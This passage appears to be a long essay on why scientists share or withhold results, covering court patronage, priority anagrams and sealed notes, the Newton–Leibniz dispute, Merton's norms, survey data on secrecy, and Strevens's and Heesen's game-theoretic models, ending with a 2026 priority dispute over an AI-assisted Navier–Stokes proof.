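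Kepler's career gives David's argument some further support. By the age of forty-two, Kepler had published four major books, while Galileo at that age had published one slim manual. Biagioli explains the difference partly by how they earned their living. Galileo's university paid him whether he published or not. The emperor paid Kepler irregularly, so Kepler needed books to justify his title and to earn money from dedications. If the two men were typical, court mathematicians should have published more than professors of similar ability. Two careers are too few to establish this, but historians could test it by counting the publications of both groups.

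### Other explanations of openness

William Eamon puts more weight on printing. From the middle of the sixteenth century, printers profited from "books of secrets", collections of recipes for medicines, dyes and metals. A printer could make money by revealing a secret to thousands of customers, whatever any prince wanted. If this trade drove openness, openness should have spread with presses and readers, including to towns without a court. Printing made disclosure cheaper, but Galileo twice used it to protect his claim to an instrument or a discovery without revealing how to make the instrument. Wilding also credits Eamon with showing that secrecy was more than an inventor's tactic, since philosophers thought of nature as keeping secrets that they had to force out of her.

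The historian Pamela Long finds openness among artisans and authors well before Galileo. Engineers, architects and mining experts wrote books that explained their techniques, often with a ruler's encouragement. This complicates David's account, because it suggests that openness did not require mathematics that patrons could not follow, and that rulers sometimes enjoyed displaying useful knowledge too. But it also supports his view that patrons liked their clients' work to be seen.

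The economic historian Joel Mokyr emphasises competition within the Republic of Letters, the network of scholars who wrote to each other across Europe. Scholars wanted each other's respect, which tended to lead to good posts. Like David, Mokyr thinks it mattered that Europe had many rulers, since a scholar in trouble with one could move to another. But he thinks the approval of other scholars counted more than a patron's. If he is right, scholars should have shared their work even where no patron was watching. Galileo's case suggests that this network was still weak in 1610. Biagioli describes the people who discussed the moons as a scattered collection of physicians, courtiers, diplomats and students, with only a few professional astronomers. None of them could insist that Galileo share his methods.

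Some researchers needed no patron. A reader commenting on Klein's *Historical Origins of “Open Science”* (2008) argues that David and Arrow underrate gentlemen such as Robert Boyle, who paid for their own experiments. A curious gentleman who wants to impress his friends has good reasons to tell them what he finds, especially if they will tell him useful things in return. The reader also names Isaac Newton, but he is a poor example because he was a professor of mathematics and published little before his *Principia*. The argument about Boyle is reasonable, though it fits the later seventeenth century better than the period in which David thinks the change began.

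These explanations are compatible, and each is probably partly true. Historians would need to compare places and subjects to find out how much patronage mattered. If David is right, openness came early where several courts competed and was strongest in subjects patrons could not judge, and patrons' letters should show them asking experts for advice before appointing anyone. Long's account would look better if the earliest open writing came mostly from engineers and metalworkers. If gentlemen with private incomes disclosed as much as court mathematicians did, patronage would matter less than David thinks.

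David's evidence is uneven. Historians such as Biagioli have used court records and letters to document the patrons' love of display and the clients' pursuit of fame, but the claim that rivalry between courts improved the clients' terms comes from economic theory. David's 2001 paper describes what patrons' contracts would look like if Dixit's and Stole's models applied, and does not compare any actual contracts or salaries. The model is plausible and at least consistent with the Galileo story, but the paper offers little evidence that mathematicians did better in divided Italy than under a single powerful king.

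### From courts to academies

Natural philosophers founded the Royal Society in London in 1660, and Charles II granted it charters in 1662 and 1663. In 1666 Jean-Baptiste Colbert, chief minister to Louis XIV, set up the Académie Royale des Sciences in Paris. By 1793 about seventy more official scientific societies had followed their example.

David rejects the ideas that open science began with these foundations and that science turned to the state because it had become too expensive for private patrons. Europeans founded some 2,500 learned societies between 1500 and 1800, at least 700 of them in the sixteenth century, and most had interests much broader than science. Scientists were late to adopt a form of organisation that other scholars had invented. David quotes the historian David Lux, who argues that scientific practice changed only after science had moved into these new organisations,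 which would mean that telescopes and air pumps did not create the academies.

In David's account, the academies continued the patronage that the courts had begun. Kings still competed with one another for glory, and scientists still needed somewhere to show their work to people who could judge it. The state now gave them a more prestigious place to do so and more money. This account is persuasive as a history of who paid and why.

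This account is less complete as a history of disclosure. Biagioli thinks that the system in which Galileo earned his credit differed in scale and structure from the one that emerged later in the seventeenth century. Galileo could refuse Kepler a telescope without losing anything, because his living depended on the grand duke. A Fellow of the Royal Society who treated his colleagues that way would have had to face them at the next meeting. But the Fellows also wanted credit for discoveries they were not yet ready to explain, so the Society had to keep registers to deal with their claims.

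## How did scientists come to prove, and fight over, who was first?

Registers let researchers date a discovery before they were ready to explain it. In the seventeenth century, researchers also used scrambled messages, sealed notes and, from 1665, a printed journal. These methods differed mainly in how much the discoverer had to reveal.

### Claims in code

A discoverer with unfinished work could lose it by announcing it too early, when rivals might finish it first, or too late, when somebody else might have found it. Publishing it in scrambled form reduced both dangers. Robert Hooke, who ran the Royal Society's experiments, ended a book of 1676 with a list of discoveries. Under "the true theory of elasticity" he printed only this:

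ceiiinosssttuv

Hooke had made the anagram by sorting the letters of a short Latin sentence into alphabetical order. In 1678 he published the sentence, *ut tensio, sic vis*, which means "as the extension, so the force". If a one-pound weight stretches a spring by an inch, two pounds will stretch it by two. A reader can check Hooke's claim by counting letters. The sentence has three i's, three s's, two t's and one each of c, e, n, o, u and v, the same fourteen letters as the anagram. A rival trying to recover the sentence from the anagram had about 1.2 billion arrangements to choose from.

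One weakness of anagrams is that the same letters can spell more than one sentence. When Galileo announced Saturn's odd appearance as an anagram, Kepler rearranged the letters into a clumsy Latin line about two moons of Mars. A dishonest author could exploit this by printing some letters and choosing the sentence after his rivals had published. According to the British Society for the History of Mathematics' *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics*, the mathematician John Wallis called in 1668 for an international standard to prevent this, and the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens had already proposed a limit of sixty letters.

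A cipher could also show that two people had reached the same answer independently. In 1690 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz challenged mathematicians to find the curve of a hanging chain. Huygens sent him a solution in a deliberately easy cipher, assuming that Leibniz would recognise it if he had solved the problem himself. Leibniz recognised it at once and noticed that one sign differed from his own. Huygens explained that a man who receives a plain solution can always pretend he already had it. Tartaglia could have used such a method when Cardano asked for his solved problems. But both sides had to take part, and Leibniz never sent a cipher back, however often Huygens asked.

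Meanwhile, other scientists could wait years for the answer. In 1691 Jacob Bernoulli printed a puzzle containing the key property of a bent elastic beam and promised the answer by that year's harvest festival. He published it in 1694, after finding about fifty more properties of the curve. Nobody had solved the puzzle, perhaps partly because it was printed with mistakes. Another of Hooke's anagrams hid the best shape for an arch, which is the curve of a hanging chain turned upside down. Hooke died in 1703 without explaining it, and his literary executor published the answer two years later.

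### From sealed notes to a journal

A sealed note is harder to reinterpret than an anagram because it contains the discoverer's full account. An academy dates the packet and keeps it shut until the discoverer wants it opened. In November 1772 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier wrote that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, left the sealed note with the Paris academy, and had it opened the following May. The practice lasted into the twentieth century. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1970) describes how the mathematician Norbert Wiener raced a French rival, Bouligand, and sent off a short paper one day after Bouligand had left his results with the academy in a sealed envelope.

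The Royal Society's register disclosed more, because the Society recorded work that Fellows had described to one another. It protected a Fellow only if the people who kept it were honest and discreet. Hooke came to distrust it, and the British Society for the History of Mathematics suggests that he printed his anagrams partly to avoid it. Biagioli argues in *From ciphers to confidentiality* (2012) that no system can remove this risk, because a discoverer has to hand the claim to somebody to establish priority, and that person may steal or leak it. Later scientists had the same worry about journal editors, referees and patent clerks.

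Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, launched the *Philosophical Transactions* in March 1665. Merton points out that early journals had too few good manuscripts because many researchers still preferred to keep their work to themselves. Robert Boyle was always anxious about "philosophical robbery", the theft of his ideas by people who saw his unpublished manuscripts. Oldenburg could offer him quick publication, which would establish his priority before anyone could steal the work.

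| Device | What other researchers learn when the discoverer gets a date | Whom the discoverer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram | That he claims a discovery, and perhaps its subject | Nobody, if he prints it himself |
| Sealed note | At most, that the note exists | The academy that keeps it |
| Register | Whatever the society's members hear or read | The secretary and the members |
| Journal | The discovery itself | The editor, until publication |

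Hooke used an anagram to secure a date in 1676 while keeping his law of springs to himself until 1678. An author in the *Transactions* got his date only by printing the discovery, so he earned credit by giving other researchers something they could use. But nobody had to accept Oldenburg's terms while colleagues still honoured hidden claims. Hooke published his anagrams eleven years after the journal began, and Bernoulli published his puzzle in a journal. Scientists had to stop accepting hidden claims before credit depended on disclosure, and that change took much longer than founding a journal.

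### Newton, Leibniz and a partial judge

Isaac Newton developed the calculus, the mathematics of changing quantities, in the mid-1660s but did not publish it. In October 1676 he wrote to Leibniz through Oldenburg and hid his central claim by listing only how many times each letter occurred in it. He was claiming that, given an equation containing any number of changing quantities, he could find their rates of change, and the reverse. Even a reader who decoded this would not have learned his method.

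Leibniz had found his own version by then, and he published it in 1684. Newton, who had discovered the calculus first, published no full account until 1704. Under the modern priority rule, Leibniz should have had the credit because he published first, but no such rule was settled at the time. Biagioli observes that each way of registering claims had its own definition of priority, so the 1676 cipher could count as a valid claim or as no claim at all, depending on the definition used.

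Newton's followers accused Leibniz of copying Newton's calculus. Leibniz complained to the Royal Society, whose president was Newton. Merton describes how Newton filled the investigating committee with his supporters, directed everything it did and anonymously wrote the preface to the second published version of its report. In that preface he cited the legal maxim that nobody is a proper witness in his own cause. The committee found for Newton in 1712. Historians now think that the two men discovered calculus independently.

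### What Merton concluded from the quarrels

Newton drafted at least twelve versions of his defence against Leibniz, even though he was already the most famous natural philosopher in Europe. Merton proposed an explanation of such behaviour in a 1957 lecture, starting from how common it is. Descartes, Pascal, Huygens, Laplace, Faraday and Davy all fought for priority, so a few scientists' bad tempers cannot be the whole explanation.

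He also noticed that scientists fight over priority even when they are otherwise modest, or when their admirers say they are. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, offers the rule of thumb that if a biography says a scientist cared little about priority, a reader can expect to find him in a priority dispute a few pages later. One book quotes a description of the surgeon William Halsted as indifferent to priority, then about twenty pages later prints a letter in which Halsted says he anticipated all of another surgeon's work by five or six years.

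Merton's most interesting evidence was that friends and strangers often carry on a priority dispute when they themselves have nothing to gain. The quarrel over who discovered that water is a compound is a good example. Two of the claimants, James Watt and the painfully shy Henry Cavendish, were dead by 1820. In 1839 the French astronomer François Arago took up Watt's case, and an English clergyman, William Vernon Harcourt, replied on behalf of Cavendish.

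Merton thought that such bystanders are angry because they believe somebody has broken the rule that credit belongs to whoever produced the new knowledge. From this he inferred that science as an institution values originality above all and rewards it with recognition. Once a scientist publishes a result, anyone may use it, so recognition is the only claim he keeps. Stein, in *The Economics of Science*, quotes Merton's conclusion that property rights in science are "whittled down to just this one". Scientists fight over credit as other people fight over wages. But the norms of science also require humility, and Merton used this to explain why scientists so often deny that they care about credit.

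The grandest form of scientific recognition is eponymy, the naming of a discovery after its discoverer. The law that Hooke first published as a fourteen-letter anagram is now called Hooke's law, a reward that has lasted for centuries and cost nobody anything. Eponymy is very rare, and the credit can go to the wrong person, as it did when del Ferro's rule became known as Cardano's formula. Prizes, medals and membership of academies reach more people, but most scientists have to be content with the respect of colleagues who use their work.

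### Discoveries made more than once

A priority dispute needs at least two plausible claimants, and scientists often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. Merton and Elinor Barber later studied 264 such "multiples" in detail. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a 1961 passage in which Merton went further, suggesting that all discoveries are multiples in principle and that the ones made only once need special explanation. For example, a second team may have given up when it read the first team's paper.

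That may often be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a critic who points to a discovery with only one discoverer can always get the same reply. Merton admits that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. He therefore warned funders against treating all duplicate research as waste. If they paid only one team to work on a difficult problem, it might go unsolved. Scientists also overlook published discoveries, and a finding that two people announce is more likely to get noticed.

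Merton and Barber also counted how often multiples led to a serious fight. Of the 36 from before 1700, 92 per cent did. The share fell to 72 per cent in the eighteenth century, stayed about the same in the early nineteenth, then fell to 59 per cent in the later nineteenth and 33 per cent in the first half of the twentieth. Merton thinks scientists came to expect others to be working on the same problem, and so became slower to suspect theft. Dated journal articles probably helped too, because they left less to argue about.

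Part of this decline may be an illusion. If two people in 1650 found the same thing and didn't quarrel over it, they probably left little trace of it, whereas a dispute like Tartaglia's produced many pamphlets. The 92 per cent is therefore probably too high. The same bias weakens Merton's claim that disputes are frequent, since nobody has a list of the cases in which scientists didn't quarrel. It matters less for his point about modest people and bystanders, because a few well-documented cases are enough to show that such people sometimes fight.

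Money explains some of the disputes, such as the one between Hooke and Huygens over a potentially profitable watch spring, but not the one over the calculus, which nobody could sell. Vanity may explain why discoverers fight, but not why Arago cared about Watt. National pride is a better explanation for many of the bystanders. After the discovery of Neptune in 1846, French and British astronomers quarrelled over whether Urbain Le Verrier or John Couch Adams had predicted it first, while Le Verrier and Adams became friends. But a nation can take pride in being first only if people already admire whoever was first, so this explanation relies on something like Merton's.

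More awkwardly, many supporters did have something to gain. Merton says Newton built up a corps of young mathematicians and astronomers to promote his fame. Newton had helped several of them get university posts, so they are poor examples of disinterested anger.

In *Do disputes over priority tell us anything about science?*, Gross argues that a discovery has no objective moment, and that scientists decide afterwards what counted as the discovery, and when, by the way they read one another's articles. His example is the fight between Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally over a brain hormone. If he is right, exact dates will not settle every priority dispute, because people can agree on who did what and when but still disagree about which step mattered.

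Merton's evidence supports the conclusion that scientists want recognition and think they are owed it. It is weaker support for the idea that recognition makes them publish or work harder. Testing that idea requires knowing what scientists gain by being first, which economists have since tried to measure.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. Two of the four official versions of the problem allow a smooth outside force. The related Euler equations leave out viscosity, the fluid's internal friction.

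Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, were working together on these questions in a private capacity. They used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and put their drafts into Codex. By 22 August 2026 they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. They announced it on 7 September. The next day OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can also break down under a smooth outside force.

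OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says its effort began on 1 September, after staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. About 100 AI agents first solved a version of the Euler problem with no outside force. Staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and a group of roughly 10,000 found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI says separate groups tried all four official versions, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It recognises the pair's priority on the Euler problem with an outside force. It also says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

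Buckmaster's account is less friendly. On 3 September he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI to say that he and Alpöge had results they would post shortly. Three days later OpenAI staff told him about their proof. He says they first described it as needing very little human input, but that he learned during the conversation that a whole team had worked on it, starting after information about his project had reached the company. He knew of few people trying the route with an outside force, so he was alarmed to hear that OpenAI had taken it. He says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions.

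The two sides also describe the offer that followed differently. OpenAI says it proposed a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority. Buckmaster says that one proposal was for him alone to write up the Navier–Stokes result, and that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. He says that when he threatened to go public, he got the reply *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, which Live Science used as the title of its article. He has also said that he does not know whether OpenAI used his data, and that he is not accusing anyone. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) quotes the reply of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "the approaches appear to be different" now that the company can see the pair's work.

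There is no public evidence that OpenAI copied anything, and the difference between the Euler results counts in its favour. But both sides agree that a rumour started the race. As with the transistor and Tartaglia's cubic, hearing that something could be done helped, although this rumour was partly wrong because the pair had not solved Navier–Stokes. Galileo gained several months' head start by saying little about his telescope. A company that can put 10,000 agents on a problem may need only days to catch up, which makes it much riskier to hold back a partial result. That should encourage people to publish sooner, though perhaps without improving the quality of their papers. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the pair's papers and blamed outside pressure for the rush.

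The dispute also gives discoverers a new reason to worry about the companies whose tools they use. Buckmaster and Alpöge kept their unfinished work in a competitor's tool. Computer checking can establish that a proof is correct, and a dated file can show when it existed, but neither shows where an idea came from. OpenAI holds most of the records that could settle the question of influence, and it is a party to the dispute. It did offer to show the pair its prompts, whereas Newton's committee made Leibniz no comparable offer. An outside investigator's findings, based on access to the training data, would be more convincing than the prompts alone.

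It is harder to say who would benefit from the credit. AI agents can't hold a professorship or spend prize money. OpenAI said that it would not claim the $1 million, although Mills reports that it had spent "millions of dollars" on the effort. It presented the proof as evidence of how fast its models were improving. For a company selling AI, a reputation for rapid progress is probably worth far more than the prize, so Merton's distinction between recognition and money becomes much less clear when the claimant is a firm.

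Other mathematicians soon joined in. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that twenty-five Fields medallists signed a letter criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of checking, attribution and passing on understanding. Several people were more concerned about Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two researchers in Madrid who had developed the strategy both teams relied on. The European Mathematical Society (2026) named them and Fan Zheng in its statement on the proof. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, although praising the earlier work might well have reduced his own share of the credit.

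## Do scientists share because of a norm or because it pays?

Merton's 1957 lecture explained why scientists want credit. His earlier paper, *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), described four norms that scientists expect one another to follow. They should judge a claim without regard to who makes it (universalism), treat findings as common property (communism), keep self-interest out of their work (disinterestedness) and suspend belief until they have examined the evidence (organised scepticism). By "communism" Merton meant only common ownership, which makes it wrong to keep a finding secret.

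No academy had written these norms down, so Merton inferred them from scientists' customs, their writings and what made them indignant. One of his examples is Henry Cavendish, the shy claimant in the dispute over water, who left important discoveries unpublished. Cavendish gained nothing by this, and people admired his modesty, but the novelist Aldous Huxley still thought such a man "selfish and anti-social". Merton took those words as a sign that Cavendish had broken a rule. An American court, by contrast, held in 1897 that an inventor could withhold an invention from the public because it was "his absolute property".

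The priority rule already gives a selfish scientist a reason to publish, so the norm of sharing may have very little effect. If scientists would share without the norm, a reformer who wants more openness should look at how credit is divided. If they wouldn't, openness depends on scientists holding one another to the norm, and could disappear if they stopped.

### What scientists say and what they do

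American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002) reports a survey of 1,820 research-active members of university genetics departments. Forty-nine per cent agreed completely that scientists should share their results freely with all their peers, and another 42 per cent agreed somewhat. The philosopher Heesen cites this survey and one other in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017) to support the claim that over 90 per cent of scientists recognise Merton's norm.

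However, 51 per cent of the geneticists also agreed that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority. At least two in five must have agreed with both statements. About 30 per cent had withheld results from other academics before publication at least once in the previous three years. Of these, 67 per cent said protecting their own ability to publish was a very important reason, 75 per cent said the same of protecting their students' ability to publish, and only 21 per cent said it of agreements with industrial sponsors. Their fears had some basis, because 35 per cent of those who had shared early said somebody else had beaten them to a result. But 52 per cent said sharing had led to collaborations and new publications.

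Scientists also refuse requests about work they have already published. Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002) describes a survey led by Eric Campbell. It found that 47 per cent of geneticists who had asked other academics for data, materials or information about published findings had been refused at least once in three years. Only 12 per cent admitted refusing anyone. Some probably forgot or concealed their refusals, but both figures could be accurate, because the 47 per cent counts geneticists refused at least once, not requests refused. A geneticist who makes ten requests, each with a 6 per cent chance of refusal, has a 46 per cent chance of being refused at least once.

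Harvard Medical School's *Researchers Sharing Findings Thanks to NIH Policies* cites a report from 2000 in which 44 per cent of geneticists admitted withholding data. That figure is much higher, perhaps because the question covered more kinds of data. According to MIT Technology Review, 73 per cent of the geneticists in Campbell's survey said that withholding was slowing progress in their field.

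Genetics may be unusual, since 79 per cent of the geneticists in the *American Scientist* survey had financial ties to industry. Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues (2018), in *Prepublication Disclosure Of Scientific Results*, surveyed 7,103 academics in nine fields and found that in seven of them most academics disclosed results before publication. Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication* puts the share at about 75 per cent for mathematicians, biologists and social scientists, and 67 per cent for physical scientists. But only about 6 per cent disclosed early ideas before they were sure the results were valid, and those who shared least were the most worried about rivals publishing first.

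### A contract between rivals

The philosopher Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, thinks the priority rule encourages openness after a discovery but secrecy before it, when a team's data, techniques and half-formed ideas could help a rival finish first. Yet sharing them at that stage would speed up the discovery.

His solution relies on the race-clinching probability, the chance that one team finishes first if both it and its rival would eventually succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that two teams each have a 0.5 chance of ever making a discovery, and that each would finish first half the time if both would succeed. Team A gets the credit if it succeeds and Team B fails, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It also gets the credit if both would succeed and it finishes first, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Its total chance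 of credit is 0.375.

Now suppose the teams pool what they know, which raises each team's chance of success to 0.6 and leaves them equally likely to be first if both succeed. Each team's chance of credit becomes 0.6 × 0.4 plus 0.36 × 0.5, or 0.42. Both can gain because the chance that nobody makes the discovery has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16.

Each team would still rather receive information than give it. If only Team A shares, Team B's chance of success rises to 0.6 while Team A's stays at 0.5. The chances of credit are then as follows.

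| | Team B shares | Team B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Team A shares | A 0.42, B 0.42 | A 0.35, B 0.45 |
| Team A keeps quiet | A 0.45, B 0.35 | A 0.375, B 0.375 |

Each team does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does. So both keep quiet and get 0.375 each, when they could have had 0.42 each if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table probably understates the temptation to keep quiet, since it assumes that new information makes a team more likely to succeed but no faster.

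Both teams would therefore sign an agreement to share, as long as it also bound the other team. Strevens calls this a "Hobbesian vindication" of the norm of communism, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that self-interested people would accept a ruler to escape constant conflict. On this view, the norm takes the place of a signed agreement, and disapproval like Huxley's helps to enforce it.

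The argument works if sharing doesn't change each team's chance of winning the races both could finish. Strevens shows that this condition holds if sharing raises the teams' chances of finishing without affecting their timing, lets both finish the same number of months earlier, or speeds both up by the same factor. The argument can fail if one team learns more than the other. Suppose that pooling again raises both teams' chances of finishing to 0.6, but Team B learns so much that it would now win 70 per cent of the races both could finish. Team A's chance of credit is then 0.24 plus 0.36 × 0.3, or about 0.35. It had 0.375 under secrecy, so it should refuse to share. Teams might still agree to share if they can't tell in advance who would learn more, but a team that is well ahead usually has some idea.

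Kasirzadeh, in *Scientific Collaboration and Collective Knowledge*, also objects that Strevens assumes sharing is no burden and that companies funding research may forbid it. The burden could easily matter. More than two-thirds of the geneticists in the *American Scientist* survey said the extra effort was at least moderately important in deciding whether to share early results. In the example, each team gains only 0.045 of the credit for a discovery, so a fairly small burden would cancel the benefit.

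Strevens's argument also doesn't show that sharing everything is the best possible contract. Two teams might do better to share equal amounts, or to have the stronger team share more. He answers that scientists would then have to agree on what counts as a unit of information, whereas "share everything" is a simple rule. That is sensible, although it is hard to check whether a rival has shared everything.

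### Credit along the way

The teams in this example compete for a single prize, but scientists can often publish something before they reach their goal. In 1958 Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes worked out the principle of the laser, which nobody had yet built. They could have kept it secret while they tried to build one, but they published the theory and applied for a patent. Another team built the first working laser, probably encouraged partly by Schawlow and Townes's paper. Boyer (2013), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush*, asks whether scientists should publish intermediate results like this one. In his model, they gain more from the credit for publishing than they lose by giving up their lead.

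Boyer assumed that two equally productive scientists face equally hard steps and choose to publish either every step or none. Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, reached a similar conclusion for any number of researchers with different abilities. Heesen then showed that publishing is the only stable outcome under a slightly stricter condition.

In Heesen's model, several scientists work through the same stages in the same order. Anyone who completes a stage can publish it or keep it secret and start on the next one. Publishing earns credit for that stage and any earlier unpublished ones, but it also lets the other scientists start on the next stage. A scientist who completes a stage after someone else has published it gets no credit for it. Whoever completes the last stage always publishes.

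The model treats the time each stage takes as random and assumes that past work on a stage doesn't make success any more likely in the coming week. If a stage takes a year on average, a rival who has already spent eleven months on it can still expect to need another year. This assumption is reasonable for waiting for an insight, but poor for working through a fixed number of samples. Heesen defends it by citing studies that found people's rates of producing papers and patents fitted this pattern quite well.

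### Two scientists and two stages

Anna and Ben are equally fast, and the project has two equally hard stages. The credit for the first stage is c1, and the credit for the second is c2. Ben always publishes. Anna has just finished stage one, and Ben has not.

If Anna publishes, she gets c1 for certain. Both then start stage two together, and she has an even chance of winning it. Her expected credit is

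c1 + c2/2.

If she holds the result back, she can work on stage two while Ben is still on stage one. There is an even chance that she finishes before he does, in which case she publishes both stages and gets c1 + c2. Otherwise Ben finishes stage one, publishes it and takes c1. They then race for stage two on equal terms, which is worth c2/2 to her. Her expected credit is

½(c1 + c2) + ½(c2/2) = c1/2 + 3c2/4.

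Secrecy raises her chance of winning stage two from a half to three-quarters, but it risks the credit she could have had for stage one. Publishing is better if the credit for stage two (c2) is less than twice the credit for stage one (c1).

| Credit for stage one | Credit for stage two | Expected credit if Anna publishes | Expected credit if she holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |
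| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 27.5 |

*The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (Heesen 2017) shows that the threshold changes if one of them is faster. When the stages are equally hard, a scientist should publish if the credit for stage one divided by the credit for stage two is at least her share of their combined speed. If Anna works three times as fast as Ben, her share is three-quarters. With 10 points for stage one, she should hold back once stage two is worth more than about 13. Ben's share is a quarter, so in her position he should publish unless stage two is worth more than 40. Holding back is less risky for Anna because Ben probably won't catch up. If the model is right, the strongest teams have the most reason to keep their results secret.

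### Proportional credit

Heesen gives a condition under which everyone should publish, however fast they are. Let λ be a scientist's speed at a stage, meaning the number of such stages she would complete in a year on average. For every scientist, and for any earlier stage j and later stage k, the condition is that

cj × λj ≥ ck × λk.

Credit multiplied by speed is the credit a scientist can expect per year of work, and the condition requires that this rate never rise as the project goes on. If stage one takes a year and earns 10 points, a stage two that takes six months can earn at most 5. Heesen calls this condition Proportional Credit because it holds when each stage earns credit in proportion to its difficulty, though it also holds when earlier stages earn more than their share.

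Under this condition, he proves that scientists who want as much credit as possible will publish every stage as soon as they complete it. This holds for any number of scientists and stages, whether or not scientists can tell when a rival has finished a stage in secret. Publishing is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing policy alone. Any other equilibrium would lead to the same behaviour. If scientists can't observe their rivals' secret progress, publishing is the only equilibrium, and anyone who keeps secrets while the others publish will lose credit.

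Real scientists don't calculate like this, so another of Heesen's theorems covers people who learn by trial and error. They usually repeat what they did on the last project, occasionally try something else, and keep the change if it earned them more credit. If they experiment rarely enough, all of them will eventually be publishing almost all of the time, even if nobody in the model disapproves of secrecy.

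Scientists may withhold early results when later stages earn too much credit for the time they take. In one of Heesen's examples, two equally fast scientists can earn 16 points of credit for each stage, but stage two takes only a third as long as stage one. If both publish their stage-one results, each expects 16 points. If only one holds back, that scientist expects 17 and the other 15. So both hold back, and each still expects 16 points. But if stage one takes each of them a year on average and stage two takes four months, the project takes an average of 9.5 months instead of the 8 it would take if they published.

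Scientists might care about that delay because they could be earning credit on another project. A scientist who holds back while the other publishes earns 17 points in an average of 8.75 months, or 1.94 a month. If both publish, each earns 2 a month. So a scientist who expects many such races should publish even in this case.

Secrecy wastes much more time when many people are working on a long project. Suppose ten equally able researchers work on a project with ten steps, each of which would take one researcher a month on average. The project takes about a month if everyone publishes each step, but even the quickest researcher will need more than five months if everyone works in secret. Banerjee and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also find that when a project pays only for its last step, as a product might for a company, everyone keeps their results secret until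 the end.

### Where the rewards run out

Heesen acknowledges that scientists tend to reward work for its importance rather than its difficulty, and that whoever completes the final step may get a large share of the credit. The Clay Institute's million-dollar prize for the Navier–Stokes problem is an extreme case, because it is for the final answer. Tartaglia may have had a similar reason for keeping his rule secret while he worked on the harder cubics. Heesen expects secrecy in such cases, and suggests that scientists could reduce it by rewarding each step in proportion to its difficulty.

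Banerjee and colleagues similarly recommend breaking large problems into small tasks and giving credit for each. Mathematicians in the Polymath project already solve problems together in public online through small contributions. The project published its first results under a shared pseudonym, but later began to record who had contributed what. This approach seems good for problems that everyone agrees are worth solving. As a general rule, though, rewarding difficulty would also reward hard work on things that nobody needs, and colleagues may not know how hard a step was until somebody has done it.

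These models also assume that nobody gives up before the project is finished. In practice, a team may publish a strong early result partly to persuade its rivals to work on something else, and some researchers surveyed by Thursby and colleagues said they disclosed early to deter competition. Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* models this effect among competing firms. When competition for customers is weak, a leading firm discloses results that are promising enough to make its rival quit, but it may keep very good results secret. When competition is strong, it may keep all its results secret.

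A more serious limitation is that Heesen's argument covers only results big enough to publish. Strevens objects that raw data and details of methods would stay hidden, although Merton's norm requires scientists to share those too. Heesen replies that scientists are much less likely to share these, so a norm that covers them may not exist. He says that people who want them shared should give credit for sharing them.

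The surveys support Heesen's reply up to a point. A geneticist who gets a request about a published paper has already received credit for it, and helping takes time and may strengthen a competitor, so it isn't surprising that 47 per cent of those who asked had been refused at least once. But if only credit mattered, refusals should be far more common than the surveys suggest. Some geneticists may have helped because they expected a favour in return or hoped to be co-authors, but others probably helped because they thought they should.

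### How the norm began

Heesen thinks that credit also explains where the norm of sharing came from. If so, scientists must have cared about priority before the norm existed. He points out that Galileo was already protecting his priority with an anagram in 1610, whereas the norm became established only around 1665, with the first scientific journals. He recognises that this order of events does not prove his explanation.

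Galileo's anagram also causes a problem for the explanation. In Heesen's model, Anna can't claim credit for stage one without telling Ben how to do it. If her colleagues accepted anagrams, she could date her claim and keep her lead, so a desire for credit would make her secretive. Her expected credit would then be c1 + 3c2/4, which is always more than the c1 + c2/2 she gets by publishing. With 10 points for each stage, that is 17.5 instead of 15.

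The pursuit of credit encourages scientists to share only where their peers no longer accept claims to discoveries kept secret. Heesen takes the priority rule as given, but the rule is itself a shared expectation about who deserves credit. He may be right that scientists don't need a separate norm of sharing, but they do need a norm of denying credit to people who haven't shared.

### How norm and reward work together

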